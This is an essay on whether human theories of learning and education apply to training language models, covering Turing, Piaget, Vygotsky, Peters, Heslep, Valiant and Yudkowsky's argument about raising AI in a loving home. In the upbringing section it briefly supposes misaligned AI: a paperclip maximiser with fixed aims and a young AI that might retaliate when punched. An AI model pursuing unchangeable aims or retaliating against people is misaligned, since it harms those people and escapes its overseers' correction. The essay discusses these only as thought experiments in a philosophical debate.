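# Whether human theories of learning and education apply to the training of artificial minds

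## How children are taught and how models are trained

Theories of learning try to explain how people gain new knowledge and skills, and theories of education try to explain how teachers can help. Psychologists and philosophers developed nearly all of these theories by watching, teaching and thinking about human beings, mostly children. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also acquire their abilities by learning, and the people who build them use words such as "teacher", "student" and "reward". In the 1940s, when hardly any computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing had already raised the question of whether theories of human learning apply to machines.

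### Turing's child machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing used the human brain as a guide. He argued that people realise their intellectual potential only with suitable education, so he looked for a similar way to teach machines. He imagined an "unorganised machine", a network of simple elements with largely random connections, and suggested that a human infant's cortex is such a machine. Rewards and punishments would then organise it. In one example, he continued the teaching until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, an early computer he had designed.

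In the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what is now called the Turing test, Turing (1950) proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. An adult mind, he wrote, is the product of its state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. He estimated that programming an adult mind directly would take about sixty people fifty years at his own working speed. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

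Turing thought ordinary schooling would have to be adapted for a machine. A machine without legs could not fill the coal scuttle, it might have no eyes, and other children at school would make fun of it. He considered these obstacles minor. Helen Keller, deaf and blind from infancy, had been educated, and he took her case as evidence that teaching needs only some means of two-way communication.

Turing defined a reward as a signal that makes the events before it more likely to recur, and a punishment as one that makes them less likely. He pointed out that neither definition requires the machine to feel anything. But a pupil who learns only from such signals receives very little information, no more than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing.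 The teacher therefore also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving orders.

A year later, Turing's radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* described education as a selection of experiences that speeds up a machine's development. He wanted a schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings and had two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, which is impossible with a child. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (Nguyen, 2024) presents developmental robotics, which tries to have robots acquire skills as infants do, as a continuation of Turing's suggestion. Language models were developed in a different way.

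### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called weights. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program measures the prediction error, which is the gap between these probabilities and the token that did come next. The program then changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable, and moves on to more text. Everything the network learns this way is stored in its weights.

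A much simpler system shows what one such change looks like. Boyd-Graber, in *Stocastic Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, works through a classifier that sorts short strings of letters into class 1 or class 0, with one weight for each letter. The rule is:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − prediction) × input

The first string contains the letter A four times and belongs to class 1. All the weights start at zero, so the classifier predicts 0.5, which favours neither class. With a step size of 1, the weight for A becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2. The weight for D stays at zero because the string contains no D. The letter A now pushes the classifier towards class 1.

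The next string belongs to class 0 and shares the letters B and C with its predecessor. The new weights wrongly give it a probability of about 0.97 of being in class 1, so the correction pulls the weights for B and C back down. A new lesson can therefore partly undo an old one whenever the two share features. Training a language model works the same way, but with many layers of calculation and on a far larger scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2026).

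Developers apply this procedure in phases. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this corpus as typically a mixture of web pages, books and articles. The pre-trained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it, updating the weights in the same way but on thousands to millions of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses.

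In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains how the scores can reflect human preferences. People compare answers and say which is better, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgements and score the language model's answers. Developers also limit the size of each update to keep the language model from losing its command of language. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning, which gives the model correct answers to reproduce, with reinforcement learning, which gives it feedback on its own answers. Developers use reward only after the model has done most of its learning through prediction. This order fits Turing's point about information rather well, because pre-training yields a correction at every token, whereas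 a reward may be one number for a whole page of work.

Unlike training, in-context learning does not change the model's weights. If a user's prompt includes three sentences written in an invented code, each with its translation, the model may translate a fourth correctly. The network retains nothing from these examples after the conversation ends.

### What the human theories claim

Behaviourism, whose best-known advocate was the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, explains learning by its consequences. Behaviour becomes more frequent when it is reinforced and dies away when it is not. The teacher arranges the reinforcement, first rewarding rough approximations to the desired behaviour and then gradually raising the standard, which Skinner called shaping. He distrusted punishment because he thought it suppresses behaviour without replacing it with anything better. The teacher needs to know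 what the pupil did and what followed, and can explain the learning without referring to the pupil's thoughts.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children build their own understanding by acting on the world. They fit new experiences into their existing schemes and revise those schemes when the experiences don't fit. He held that this understanding develops through four stages in a fixed order. Infants think by sensing and moving. From about two, children use words and images but reason unreliably. From about seven, they reason logically about concrete things, and from about eleven, they can reason about abstractions and hypotheses. On this view, children who are taught something too early can recite it but don't understand it.

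The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave other people a much larger part in children's learning. His zone of proximal development, in the definition Nguyen quotes, is the distance between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with an adult's guidance or with more capable peers. Good teaching aims at that zone. The American psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues later called the kind of help that suits it "scaffolding". A tutor takes over the parts of a task that are beyond the child and hands them back as the child becomes able to manage them, so the help is temporary.

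Theories of moral education ask how someone becomes good as well as competent. Aristotle thought people become good through habituation. They become just by doing just acts, much as builders learn by building, so he would have a teacher begin with conduct. A fully virtuous person, he added, must also choose such acts knowingly and for their own sake. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied the reasons people give for their moral judgments. He asked children and adults whether, for example, a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and classified their justifications rather than their verdicts. His six stages run from avoiding punishment, through meeting other people's expectations and upholding the law, to principles that a person would apply even against the law. His work encouraged teachers to begin moral education with argument.

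### How the two learners differ

The easiest difference to measure is the amount of language. A child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). Researchers often use a round figure of 100 million words by about age 12, as *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) does. At Frank's monthly rates, a child would hear 14 to 144 million words by that age, so the round figure is plausible for a child who hears a lot of speech.

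DeepSeek pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, that is roughly 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the 12-year-old's total. A child hearing a million words a month would need about two million years to catch up. Published descriptions sometimes understate the gap. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts it at three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures, 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 100 million words for a 13-year-old, differ by a factor of 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude. These comparisons cover only words, and a child also sees and touches things and gets answers back. Still, much of human teaching exists because lessons are short and pupils cannot hear everything a million times. Methods designed for those limits may be less useful for a learner without them.

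A language model also has no body through which to learn. Nguyen describes enactivism, the view that thinking depends on the kind of body an organism has and on what that body can do. Piaget's first stage consists of this sort of bodily learning. A model skips that stage and starts with text written largely by and for people who have been through it. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, favour systems that develop as infants do, but they report that such projects have typically stopped short of the level of a two-year-old. They compare language models to pedantic children with book knowledge and no experience.

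A learner's needs affect how it can be taught as much as its body does. Turing remarked that his machine would not need to eat or desire to smoke. Infants come with hunger, fear and an attachment to the people who care for them, and parents' rewards and punishments act on all of these. In a model's training, reward is a number that determines how the weights change, and developers decide what to reward. The procedure would run the same way whether or not the model felt anything.

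Copying a model has no human counterpart. Developers save a model's weights at intervals and can return to any saved version, as Turing's mechanic could. DeepSeek trains separate experts in mathematics, coding and other subjects from a shared base model, then uses them as teachers for a single model that combines their skills, a technique called distillation. To do the same, a school would have to send duplicates of one pupil to several faculties at once. Developers can also train identical copies with one lesson changed, an experiment that nobody can run on a child.

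A child babbles, imitates, listens to explanations and gets told off in one afternoon, and learns from all of it. A model goes through different kinds of training in separate phases, and its weights ordinarily stop changing when people start to use it. In 2023 Stefik and Price noted that language models could not update themselves during an interaction except through their context. Three years later DeepSeek still lists online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, among the paradigms left to explore.

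### Three ways a theory can apply

Children and models learn so differently that the question "does the theory hold for machines?" is too vague to answer. It could be asking whether the two share a pattern, a method or a mechanism. They share a pattern if the model develops as the theory says people do, for instance by acquiring skills in the same order. They share a method if the teaching the theory recommends also improves the model, and a mechanism if that teaching works for the same reason in both. A developer who only wants better results needs only a shared method, but someone who wants to predict what will happen in untried conditions needs a shared mechanism, because a resemblance in outcomes may disappear when the conditions change.

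Making a model more human-like in one respect can help it learn without making it resemble humans in others. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that giving transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a human-like limit on memory helped them learn language but made them worse at predicting how long people take to read.

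Early word learning shows how pattern and method can agree while the mechanism differs. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of videos from the daily lives of children aged 6 to 36 months. The patterns were similar in that the probabilities the models gave to individual words correlated with children's learning of those words. The models also did better on some children's transcripts than on others, and the better transcripts broadly shared the features that make good input for a child, including features of the interaction between speakers. This at least suggests the same method, although the evidence is only correlational because nobody changed how the children's families talked.

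Frank looked at what each additional experience contributes. He pictures every word as a bucket and every hearing of it as a drop; the child learns the word when the bucket is full. In his model a child's ability at age t is

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ a reference age and H a constant for waking hours. The chance that the child says a word depends on θ minus the word's difficulty. The important term is κ. If it equals 1, the drops stay the same size throughout childhood, and if it is greater than 1, later drops are bigger. Using parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

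He then trained small GPT-2-style models on 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The models' κ values clustered around 1, meaning that learning did not accelerate. He also found no acceleration when he trained new models on increasingly large samples, starting at half a million words.

The models Frank tested resemble children in which words they learn easily, but their learning does not speed up as children's does. This difference is evidence about mechanism because Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up through growth in memory and processing speed, and through "learning to learn", in which the words a child already knows help to make sense of new ones. Early vocabulary seems to make later words easier for a child to learn, but it did not do so for these models. A model does not mature in the relevant sense, and it is unclear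 whether ordinary pre-training gives it anything like a child's growing powers of inference. In-context learning might be a partial equivalent, but it usually appears only after far more data than a child receives. Frank's evidence comes from statistical fit rather than a controlled change to anyone's learning, and his models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones might behave differently.

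## What makes a mind educable

In ordinary English, people condition rats, train dogs, teach children to swim and educate them at school. AI developers use "training" for every procedure that adjusts a model's weights, so the word alone does not show which of these activities a procedure resembles. That resemblance affects which human theories could apply. Skinner's account of reinforcement requires only a learner whose behaviour changes with its consequences. A theory of education may assume a pupil who understands the lesson, cares about it or takes part willingly, and would be of little use with a learner that could do none of these.

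### Conditioning, training, teaching and education

Conditioning changes behaviour by linking it to a stimulus or a consequence, and it works whether or not the learner understands its purpose. A smoker might ask her doctor for a drug that makes cigarettes taste foul. The treatment is still conditioning, even though she understands how the drug works and has good reasons for taking it. Her understanding only led her to the treatment. The foul taste discourages her from smoking, and it would do the same to someone who had swallowed the drug by mistake.

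Training builds a skill to some standard. In *Ethics and Education*, the British philosopher R. S. Peters (1966) remarked that people normally say "train" when they have a specific outside purpose in mind, such as filling a job. He described a highly trained scientist who understands his subject and keeps to its standards but has no idea how his work connects with anything else. Peters thought we might still refuse to call this man educated.

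*The Pedagogical Pentagon* (Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, 2017) broadly defines teaching as "the intentional act of helping another system learn". It describes a chess teacher who explains the game aloud without knowing that his pupil is deaf. He intends to help, but the pupil learns nothing, so he is teaching only if the word covers trying as well as succeeding, which it usually does. Some philosophers add that a teacher must respect the pupil's own judgment, which excludes even effective propaganda.

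Education has broader aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) describes it as the promotion of desirable forms of learning and personal development, through practices that range from instruction and coaching to supervised play. A traveller who says that sharing a compartment with his neighbour was "a real education" is an awkward case, because nobody planned it. Peters treated this as a peripheral use of the word, whose central uses involve something that people deliberately arrange for themselves or for others.

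### Peters's criteria

Peters became professor of the philosophy of education at the University of London's Institute of Education in 1962. White and White (2022), who were among his first appointments there, write in *Richard Peters and his legacy* that he wanted to make the subject a proper branch of philosophy by analysing its central concepts. He doubted that one formula could fit every use of "education", and looked for criteria that hold for most of its central uses.

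He compared education to reform. "Gardening" names a particular kind of activity, but "reform" and "education" set conditions that an activity has to meet. People can educate themselves in solitary confinement, with a tutor or in a lecture hall with 500 others. So training a model would count as education if it met those conditions, even though the procedure consists of a program adjusting numbers.

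On Peters's account, education passes on something worthwhile in a morally acceptable way. He thought it a contradiction to say that someone had been educated but had in no way changed for the better. An anthropologist can describe a tribe's education system without admiring it, but she is then reporting what the tribe thinks worthwhile. Conditioning may fail the requirement that the method be morally acceptable. An educated person also understands principles, in addition to having skills or knowing many facts, and this understanding affects how she sees things. Someone who can answer any examination question about history, but looks at the buildings around him exactly as he did before, is merely knowledgeable. An educated person also cares about the standards of what she has learned, for example that a claim should have evidence behind it, and sees how one subject bears on others. The Stanford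 Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Peters saw education as an initiation in which pupils voluntarily join a tradition and may later revise its standards.

Some of these conditions can be tested fairly directly in models. To find out whether a new piece of knowledge has changed a model's "outlook", a developer could fine-tune the model on a fact and then ask questions that depend on the fact but don't mention it. Caring is harder to test. If a model checks its evidence on request, that shows little about whether it cares. A better test would be whether it still checks when nobody asks and a careless answer would score just as well.

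Peters's separation of education from training is harder to apply to language models. He held that education has no purpose beyond itself, because it already consists in passing on what is valuable. Companies build language models to sell, so on this view one might say that companies only train the models and never educate them, whatever the models come to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his argument unpersuasive, since education could contain goods of its own and also serve the economy or the state. This seems right, because what a learner gains does not depend on why somebody paid for the lessons. A nursing student who takes a course to get a job may still come to think differently about illness.

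### Heslep's argument about computers

The philosopher Robert Heslep (2011), in *Education for Computers*, asked directly whether a machine could be educable. One can set out his argument in six steps:

1. Engineers who speak of educating computers have no definite idea of education.
2. Without one, they cannot say which features a computer needs in order to be educable.
3. Modern standard English does contain such an idea, and it requires an educable being to be capable of consciousness and voluntary action.
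4. Computers do not have these capacities.
5. So no computer is educable in the ordinary sense.
6. Anyone who still wants a concept of educable computers has to drop consciousness from it, and either drop voluntariness or modify it.

Heslep's own concept leaves out consciousness, changes the ordinary notion of voluntariness and keeps every other criterion. He calls it non-standard but not arbitrary, because ordinary speakers and AI engineers can still use it to talk about much the same thing.

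The claim that computers lack these capacities is the only step that concerns machines rather than words, and it is the step most open to dispute because there is no agreed test for consciousness. The ordinary concept does not exclude a being just because it was made. Frankenstein's creature, who is conscious and acts as he chooses, would satisfy it, and so would a conscious computer with a will of its own. Heslep's revision is therefore needed only for machines that lack these capacities, or for those where nobody can tell whether they do.

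So far, it seems reasonable to drop consciousness, as Heslep does. Suppose a surgeon could implant Portuguese in a patient under anaesthetic, and she woke up fluent. Most people would agree that she knows Portuguese but hesitate to say that anyone had educated her. This seems to support the ordinary concept, but the hesitation remains even if she was awake throughout, aware of every word as it arrived and unable to do anything about it. We probably hesitate because she never got to try anything, make a mistake or ask a question, and a machine might be able to do these things whether or not it is conscious.

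It is less clear that the other criteria still apply after the change. Peters said that in forms of thought where proof is possible, elegance and cogency must be *felt* to matter. If only a conscious being can feel that something matters, then removing consciousness also removes caring, or reduces it to a pattern of behaviour. Changing "for the better" raises a similar difficulty. Education normally makes a child's own life go better, but a machine with no experiences may have no life that could go better or worse. If so, it improves only as a tool does, which is close to what Peters meant by training.

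Voluntariness can be defined in several ways, and whether a system counts as a voluntary learner depends heavily on the definition. If an action is voluntary whenever it comes from a system's own internal state, even a thermostat acts voluntarily. A stricter definition would require that the system could have acted differently if given a good reason. For learning, one might require that the learner be able to withhold attention. The law requires children to go to school, but a bored child can still look out of the window, so a teacher has to win her attention.

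A model cannot ignore fine-tuning as a student can ignore a lesson. Its weights change regardless of how it would answer if asked whether it wanted the lesson. Reinforcement learning gives the model slightly more influence over what it learns, because it can reward only answers that the model produces. Heslep's second revision fits a model's reading of a prompt better than it fits the weight changes that developers call training, because a model may follow, misapply or refuse an instruction in a prompt, and a user can offer reasons that change its response.

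### Valiant's three abilities

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave learning from examples a standard mathematical definition in 1984. In *The Parameters of Educability*, Valiant (2024) defines educability as a capability for acquiring and applying knowledge, and specifies it by what a system accomplishes, without reference to consciousness or will. He also leaves out emotions, vision and motor skills, because other animals have them too and he is looking for the ability that lets only humans build civilisations.

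According to Valiant, an educable system can do three things. It can learn from examples well enough to handle new cases correctly. It can take in an explicit instruction, such as a recipe or a computer program, and apply it later. And it can chain together knowledge it acquired at different times, whether from examples or from instructions. The chaining happens in what he calls the Mind's Eye, a kind of working memory that represents the objects in a situation and the relations between them. He claims that no two of these abilities would be enough to describe what is special about human thinking.

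His 1984 definition of learning from examples has the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC learner must, with high probability, arrive at a rule that makes few mistakes on new cases, and must do so without an impractical amount of data or calculation. In the simplest version, the learner has N candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all the examples so far. The number of examples m that is certain to be enough is

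m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

where ε is the share of new cases that the rule may get wrong, and δ is the chance that the learner ends up with a worse rule than that.

Suppose a girl learning to pick chanterelles has 1,000 candidate rules about colour, smell and the shape of the gills. She wants to be 99 per cent sure that the rule she chooses errs on at most 5 per cent of mushrooms. The formula gives (6.91 + 4.61)/0.05, so 231 labelled mushrooms are enough. The guarantee only covers mushrooms from the same source as her examples, so she would have to start again if she moved to another continent.

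One day the girl's aunt tells her that a lead smelter once stood in the woods, and that mushrooms near its ruins are poisonous. The girl has no examples of this, and collecting them would be dangerous. A week later she finds chanterelles beside a broken chimney, which she recognises as part of the smelter. Her Mind's Eye now holds two objects, x and y, with the attributes chanterelle(x), smelter(y) and near(x, y). She infers from her aunt's rule that the chanterelles are poisonous, and from a much older rule that she should not eat them, so she leaves them where they are. If she had not learned from examples, she could not have recognised the chanterelles. Without instruction, she would have had to discover the lead through illness. If she could not chain the two rules, she would have eaten the chanterelles despite knowing everything she needed to avoid them.

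Valiant stresses that his definition of educability includes no check on whether what a system is taught is true. He regards this as a fundamental weakness of any educable being. A student of quantum mechanics, for example, cannot repeat all the experiments. Every educable system therefore needs a policy on whom to believe. In humans, this policy changes with age. When two adults give different names to an unfamiliar object, children up to the age of three side with the more familiar adult, even one who has named things wrongly before. By five, they side with the less familiar adult if that adult has been more accurate.

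This policy is one of what Valiant calls the parameters of educability, the choices made in building and teaching an educable system. A computer's parameters include its memory and clock rate, but an educable system has many more. Besides the choice of whom to believe, Valiant discusses how the system checks a belief against the world, which methods of reasoning it learns, how it manages the limited space in its Mind's Eye, and how it forms new concepts. The teaching materials are also a parameter. In humans, evolution fixed some of these parameters and education influences others, while the designer of a machine has to decide them all.

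Valiant concludes that no single scale can rank educated minds, human or artificial, because different choices suit different environments. He expects the term "artificial general intelligence" to be no more useful than "intelligence" has been, and offers educability as a better-defined goal. In December 2024 he wrote that existing AI systems in essence only learn from examples, and that they don't generally have to decide what to believe because people select their training data. In *How to Teach Machines in Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Del Fabbro used case studies to reach the related conclusion that machine-learning models need constant care by engineers and programmers.

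It is doubtful whether Valiant's description fits language models now, or did when he wrote it. His definition concerns what a system can do, and he insists that many different mechanisms may produce the same ability. Pre-training and most fine-tuning are learning from examples, but a model that reads a new procedure in its prompt and carries it out has, at least for short procedures, done what he means by taking instruction, even though it acquired this ability from examples. Tests are needed to measure how long and complex a procedure a given model can follow without error. Models that search the web and act on what they find also have to judge which sources to trust, since nobody has selected those pages for them.

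### A theory of teaching for any learner

Valiant describes what a learner must be able to do, while Bieger and colleagues start from the teacher and propose a science of "artificial pedagogy" alongside machine learning. They argue that theories of teaching have so far assumed a human pupil, although the range of possible artificial minds is many times larger than the range of human ones. They suggest that the teacher could be a school, an AI designer, another AI system or even a mechanism built into the learner, and they see no need to reproduce the classroom.

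Their framework has five parts: the learner, the tasks and environments it encounters, testing, training and teaching. Testing draws information from the learner, training gives it knowledge, and teaching uses test results to decide what training comes next. Training here includes one-time explanations as well as repetition, so it is part of teaching, whereas Peters contrasted it with education.

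A teacher should therefore examine the learner before choosing a method. Analogies won't help a learner that cannot reason by analogy, and praise won't help one that cannot learn from reward. A learner that does badly on a test may lack the skill, may have misunderstood the instructions or may not care about doing well, and each problem needs a different response. Bieger and colleagues say that the assumptions behind human theories typically do not hold for AI, but they think it is worth finding out which theories suit which systems. They think Vygotsky's zone of proximal development seems applicable to many kinds of learner, and they suggest that Piaget's stages might be adapted.

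They present no experiments and admit that a full theory is far beyond their paper. Their definition of teaching is also very permissive. It doesn't require worthwhile content or an acceptable manner, and they count changing a learner's preferences as a possible objective. Someone who skilfully manipulated a pupil into better habits would be a good teacher by this standard. Such a broad definition may be harmless in a theory of what works, but it leaves out much of what parents want to know about a school.

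### Four cases

Applying these accounts to the same four cases makes their differences clearer. The first is an ordinary thermostat. The second is a parrot that has learned to say "good night" when its owner turns out the light. The third is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned on several thousand of a company's replies to customers. In the fourth, a user tells the same model that an old town archive counts 1742 as year 0, and asks who was president of the United States during the flood of year 58. The model answers that year 58 is 1800, so the president was John Adams.

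| Case | Peters: is this education? | Heslep: conscious and capable of voluntary action? | Valiant: which abilities does it show? | Bieger and colleagues: can one teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | None | No |
| Parrot | No, training or conditioning | Probably yes | Learning from examples | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | Probably not, closer to training | No | Learning from examples | Yes |
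| Model with a new rule in its prompt | Doubtful | No | Instruction and chaining | Yes |

Only the thermostat gets the same verdict throughout, and even that depends on the kind of thermostat. A "smart" thermostat that adjusts its schedule to its owner's habits learns from examples, so it is teachable in a small way.

The parrot fits Heslep's ordinary concept better than the language model does, while the model better fits Valiant's. A parrot is very likely conscious and can certainly refuse to cooperate, but nobody can explain the archive's calendar to it. The reverse is true of the model. Someone who thinks education is something done with and for a pupil will find the parrot the more promising candidate, if a limited one, while someone who thinks it is mainly a way of passing on knowledge will choose the model.

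The last two rows describe the same model, which is a reason to separate whether a learner is educable from whether a particular episode is education. Fine-tuning on customer replies looks like training at best, but this does not show that the model can do nothing more. When it worked out the date of the flood, it combined a rule it had just read with history from pre-training, and it could have explained the steps. Peters would presumably object that the calendar has not changed how the model sees anything. The model also loses the rule when the conversation ends.

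Developers can make such a rule last by having the model answer thousands of questions with the rule in its prompt, then fine-tuning it on those answers with the rule removed. The resulting model can convert the archive's dates without the rule in its prompt. For Valiant, how the rule got into the weights matters less than whether the model can apply it to new dates and combine it with other knowledge. Peters would want to know whether the model grasps the principle behind its answers. One could start to test this by telling the model that a second town counts its years from 1803 and checking whether it converts that town's dates correctly.

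## Whether an upbringing works on a mind not built like ours

A mind that can learn facts and procedures from a teacher will not necessarily become kind because its teachers are kind. Still, people have often proposed making an AI good by raising it in a loving family, since this works fairly well with children. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argued that this proposal rests on an error he called the Detached Lever Fallacy. He took the name from a science-fiction story someone had described to him, in which the heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that makes the ship dematerialise and installs it on his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it operated would still be on the alien ship.

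### The argument

Yudkowsky thought that a loving home is a lever of this kind. His argument needs five premises:

1. Upbringing varies from child to child, and everyone can see it. The inherited machinery that makes children respond to it is hidden and nearly the same in all of them.
2. People notice causes that vary, so they credit upbringing with results that also depend on the machinery.
3. A conditional response, which develops one way in one environment and another way in another, takes more machinery than a fixed response.
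4. Growing up kind in a kind home is a conditional response, and natural selection built the machinery for it in humans.
5. An AI has no such machinery unless its makers put it there.

He concluded that a kind upbringing has no effect on a mind that lacks the machinery to respond to it. His extreme case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible. He wrote that if loving parents raised one, it would still be a paperclip maximiser.

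### The visible cause and the hidden one

The claim about hidden machinery is easier to assess in symbols. Let C be an adult's character, M the inherited machinery and U the upbringing, so that

C = f(M, U)

Research on families compares children who have roughly the same M and a different U. If it finds that affectionate homes produce kinder adults, that result by itself describes f only when M is human. Yudkowsky's examples of other minds were a fish raised as a Mormon and a lizard sent to college. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, makes the same argument in *Two paths forward* with animals that people have actually raised at home. He notes that stories of families raising wolves and chimpanzees from birth, with affection and firm limits, often end with somebody losing a limb.

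The mental machinery children are born with varies somewhat, which is how parents sometimes notice it. Two brothers with the same parents can turn out very differently, and a few children show little empathy however affectionate their home is.

Yudkowsky used creole languages to show that children's learning machinery does more than copy. Children who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of several languages, with little consistent grammar, end up speaking a full language with its own grammar. This shows that a learner's output can differ systematically from its input, but it is weaker evidence that evolution built a special device for grammar. Linguists dispute how much of a creole's grammar comes from its parent languages, and any learner that favours regular patterns would tidy up messy input to some extent.

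### Whether conditional responses are more complex

Yudkowsky used the example of a fur coat to explain why a conditional response requires more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs only a way to grow it, while an animal that grows one only in the cold also needs a way to detect cold and a connection between the detector and the coat. Someone who moves the second animal to a cold place and sees the fur appear may attribute it entirely to the cold.

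The comparison is sound for a response that evolution or an engineer has to build separately, but it fails for some general abilities, which can be easier to build as conditional responses than as fixed ones. A machine that learns whichever language surrounds it has a conditional response, unlike one that speaks French regardless of what it hears. Yet the rule for training a language model fits on a line or two, while nobody has managed to write out by hand everything a fluent French speaker knows.

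Yudkowsky also held that programming unconditional niceness would be easier than programming niceness that depends on good parents. This may be true, but the fur coat example doesn't establish it. Children learn the language around them largely by copying it, but they do more than copy the way their parents treat them. Yudkowsky pointed out that people tend to return kindness for kindness, but that too much kindness can produce a spoiled child. Abused children are more likely than others to abuse their own children, yet many become decent parents. An AI with a general learning rule would acquire this particular pattern only if something in its training taught it.

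### Hanson's question

In the comments under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that treating an AI program as a human child would not be enough. He asked whether Yudkowsky would also agree that a grown AI's state would depend on the environment that had raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the AI would depend on its environment in whatever way its programmers had designed it to.

This exchange rules out a stronger reading of the argument, that upbringing never matters to an AI. Hanson argued that C varies with U for almost any learner, and Yudkowsky argued that the designer chooses f, which need not resemble ours. With a language model, developers know the rule that produces f but cannot foresee most of its results. If a text in pre-training describes a mother comforting a boy whose dog has died, the model gets slightly better at predicting how mothers comfort boys. If she mocks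 him instead, the model learns from the passage in exactly the same way, because the rule does not treat the mother's kindness as kindness towards the model.

Yudkowsky stipulated that the paperclip maximiser has an aim that experience cannot change, so the example proves only that upbringing could not change the aims of some possible minds. A neural network in training is not obviously one of them, because training changes the same weights that produce whatever aims the network has. The comparison with the maximiser fits better after training, when a user's kindness can ordinarily affect only the current conversation.

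### What language models change

Language models learn from an enormous quantity of writing in which people take offence, sulk, apologise and forgive, so they may have acquired human-like responses that no programmer chose. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write the code for a sullen teenager line by line, but nobody builds language models that way.

Seven years earlier, Yudkowsky had come close to considering this possibility in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He imagined someone punching a young AI on the nose. A human's adrenaline rises and his fists close before he thinks. The AI has no such reflex, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. Yudkowsky expected it to have seen thousands or even millions of hints on the internet that humans punch back. But he thought it would still need a reason to do the same, and that retaliation would usually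 cause an AI far more trouble than it was worth.

He assumed that a mind can know what people do without being disposed to do it. In a pre-trained language model, that knowledge and that disposition are hard to separate, because the model only continues text in ways its training has made probable. If a developer gives it a story that stops just after a stranger punches Tom, the model will probably write an angry reply for Tom, without any further reason to retaliate. Given a dialogue with a patient and generous teacher, it will tend to write a grateful reply. So the premise that an AI has no human-like machinery unless its makers put it there is true only if "put it there" includes training the AI on text whose effects they did not foresee.

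Someone on Yudkowsky's side can answer that imitating a response is different from having its mechanism. An actor can play Othello every night without becoming violent towards his own wife. If the developer adds a sentence saying that Tom is a monk who has forgiven much worse, the model will probably write a gentle reply, because its reply depends on what the text makes likely. A real man's anger depends on his hormones, his memories and his sore nose, so adding a sentence to his description would not remove it.

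This rejoinder is right about how the responses arise, but good imitation may require more than it suggests. To predict angry people well across millions of stories, a network might need internal states that rise with each insult, last for several pages and fade after an apology. If such states also shaped the replies the model gives in its own voice, they would have many of the effects that anger has in a person. It is less clear whether they would have those effects in situations unlike anything in the training text. The words that are easy for children were also easy for the small models in Frank's study, but the models' learning did not speed up as children's does.

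### How human-like trained models remain

If models absorb human responses from human writing, they should be good at predicting what people do in psychological experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for made-up ones.

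For each response a participant gave, the researchers took the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. A probability of 80 per cent scores 0.22 and one of 20 per cent scores 1.61, so a lower average means a closer match to the participants' responses. The researchers compared base models, which have only been through pre-training, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. This further training, called post-training, made the match worse in almost every direct comparison.

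The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that process images. Psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect, so post-training has made these models only slightly less human-like. But the gap between base and post-trained models is widening. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people with each generation.

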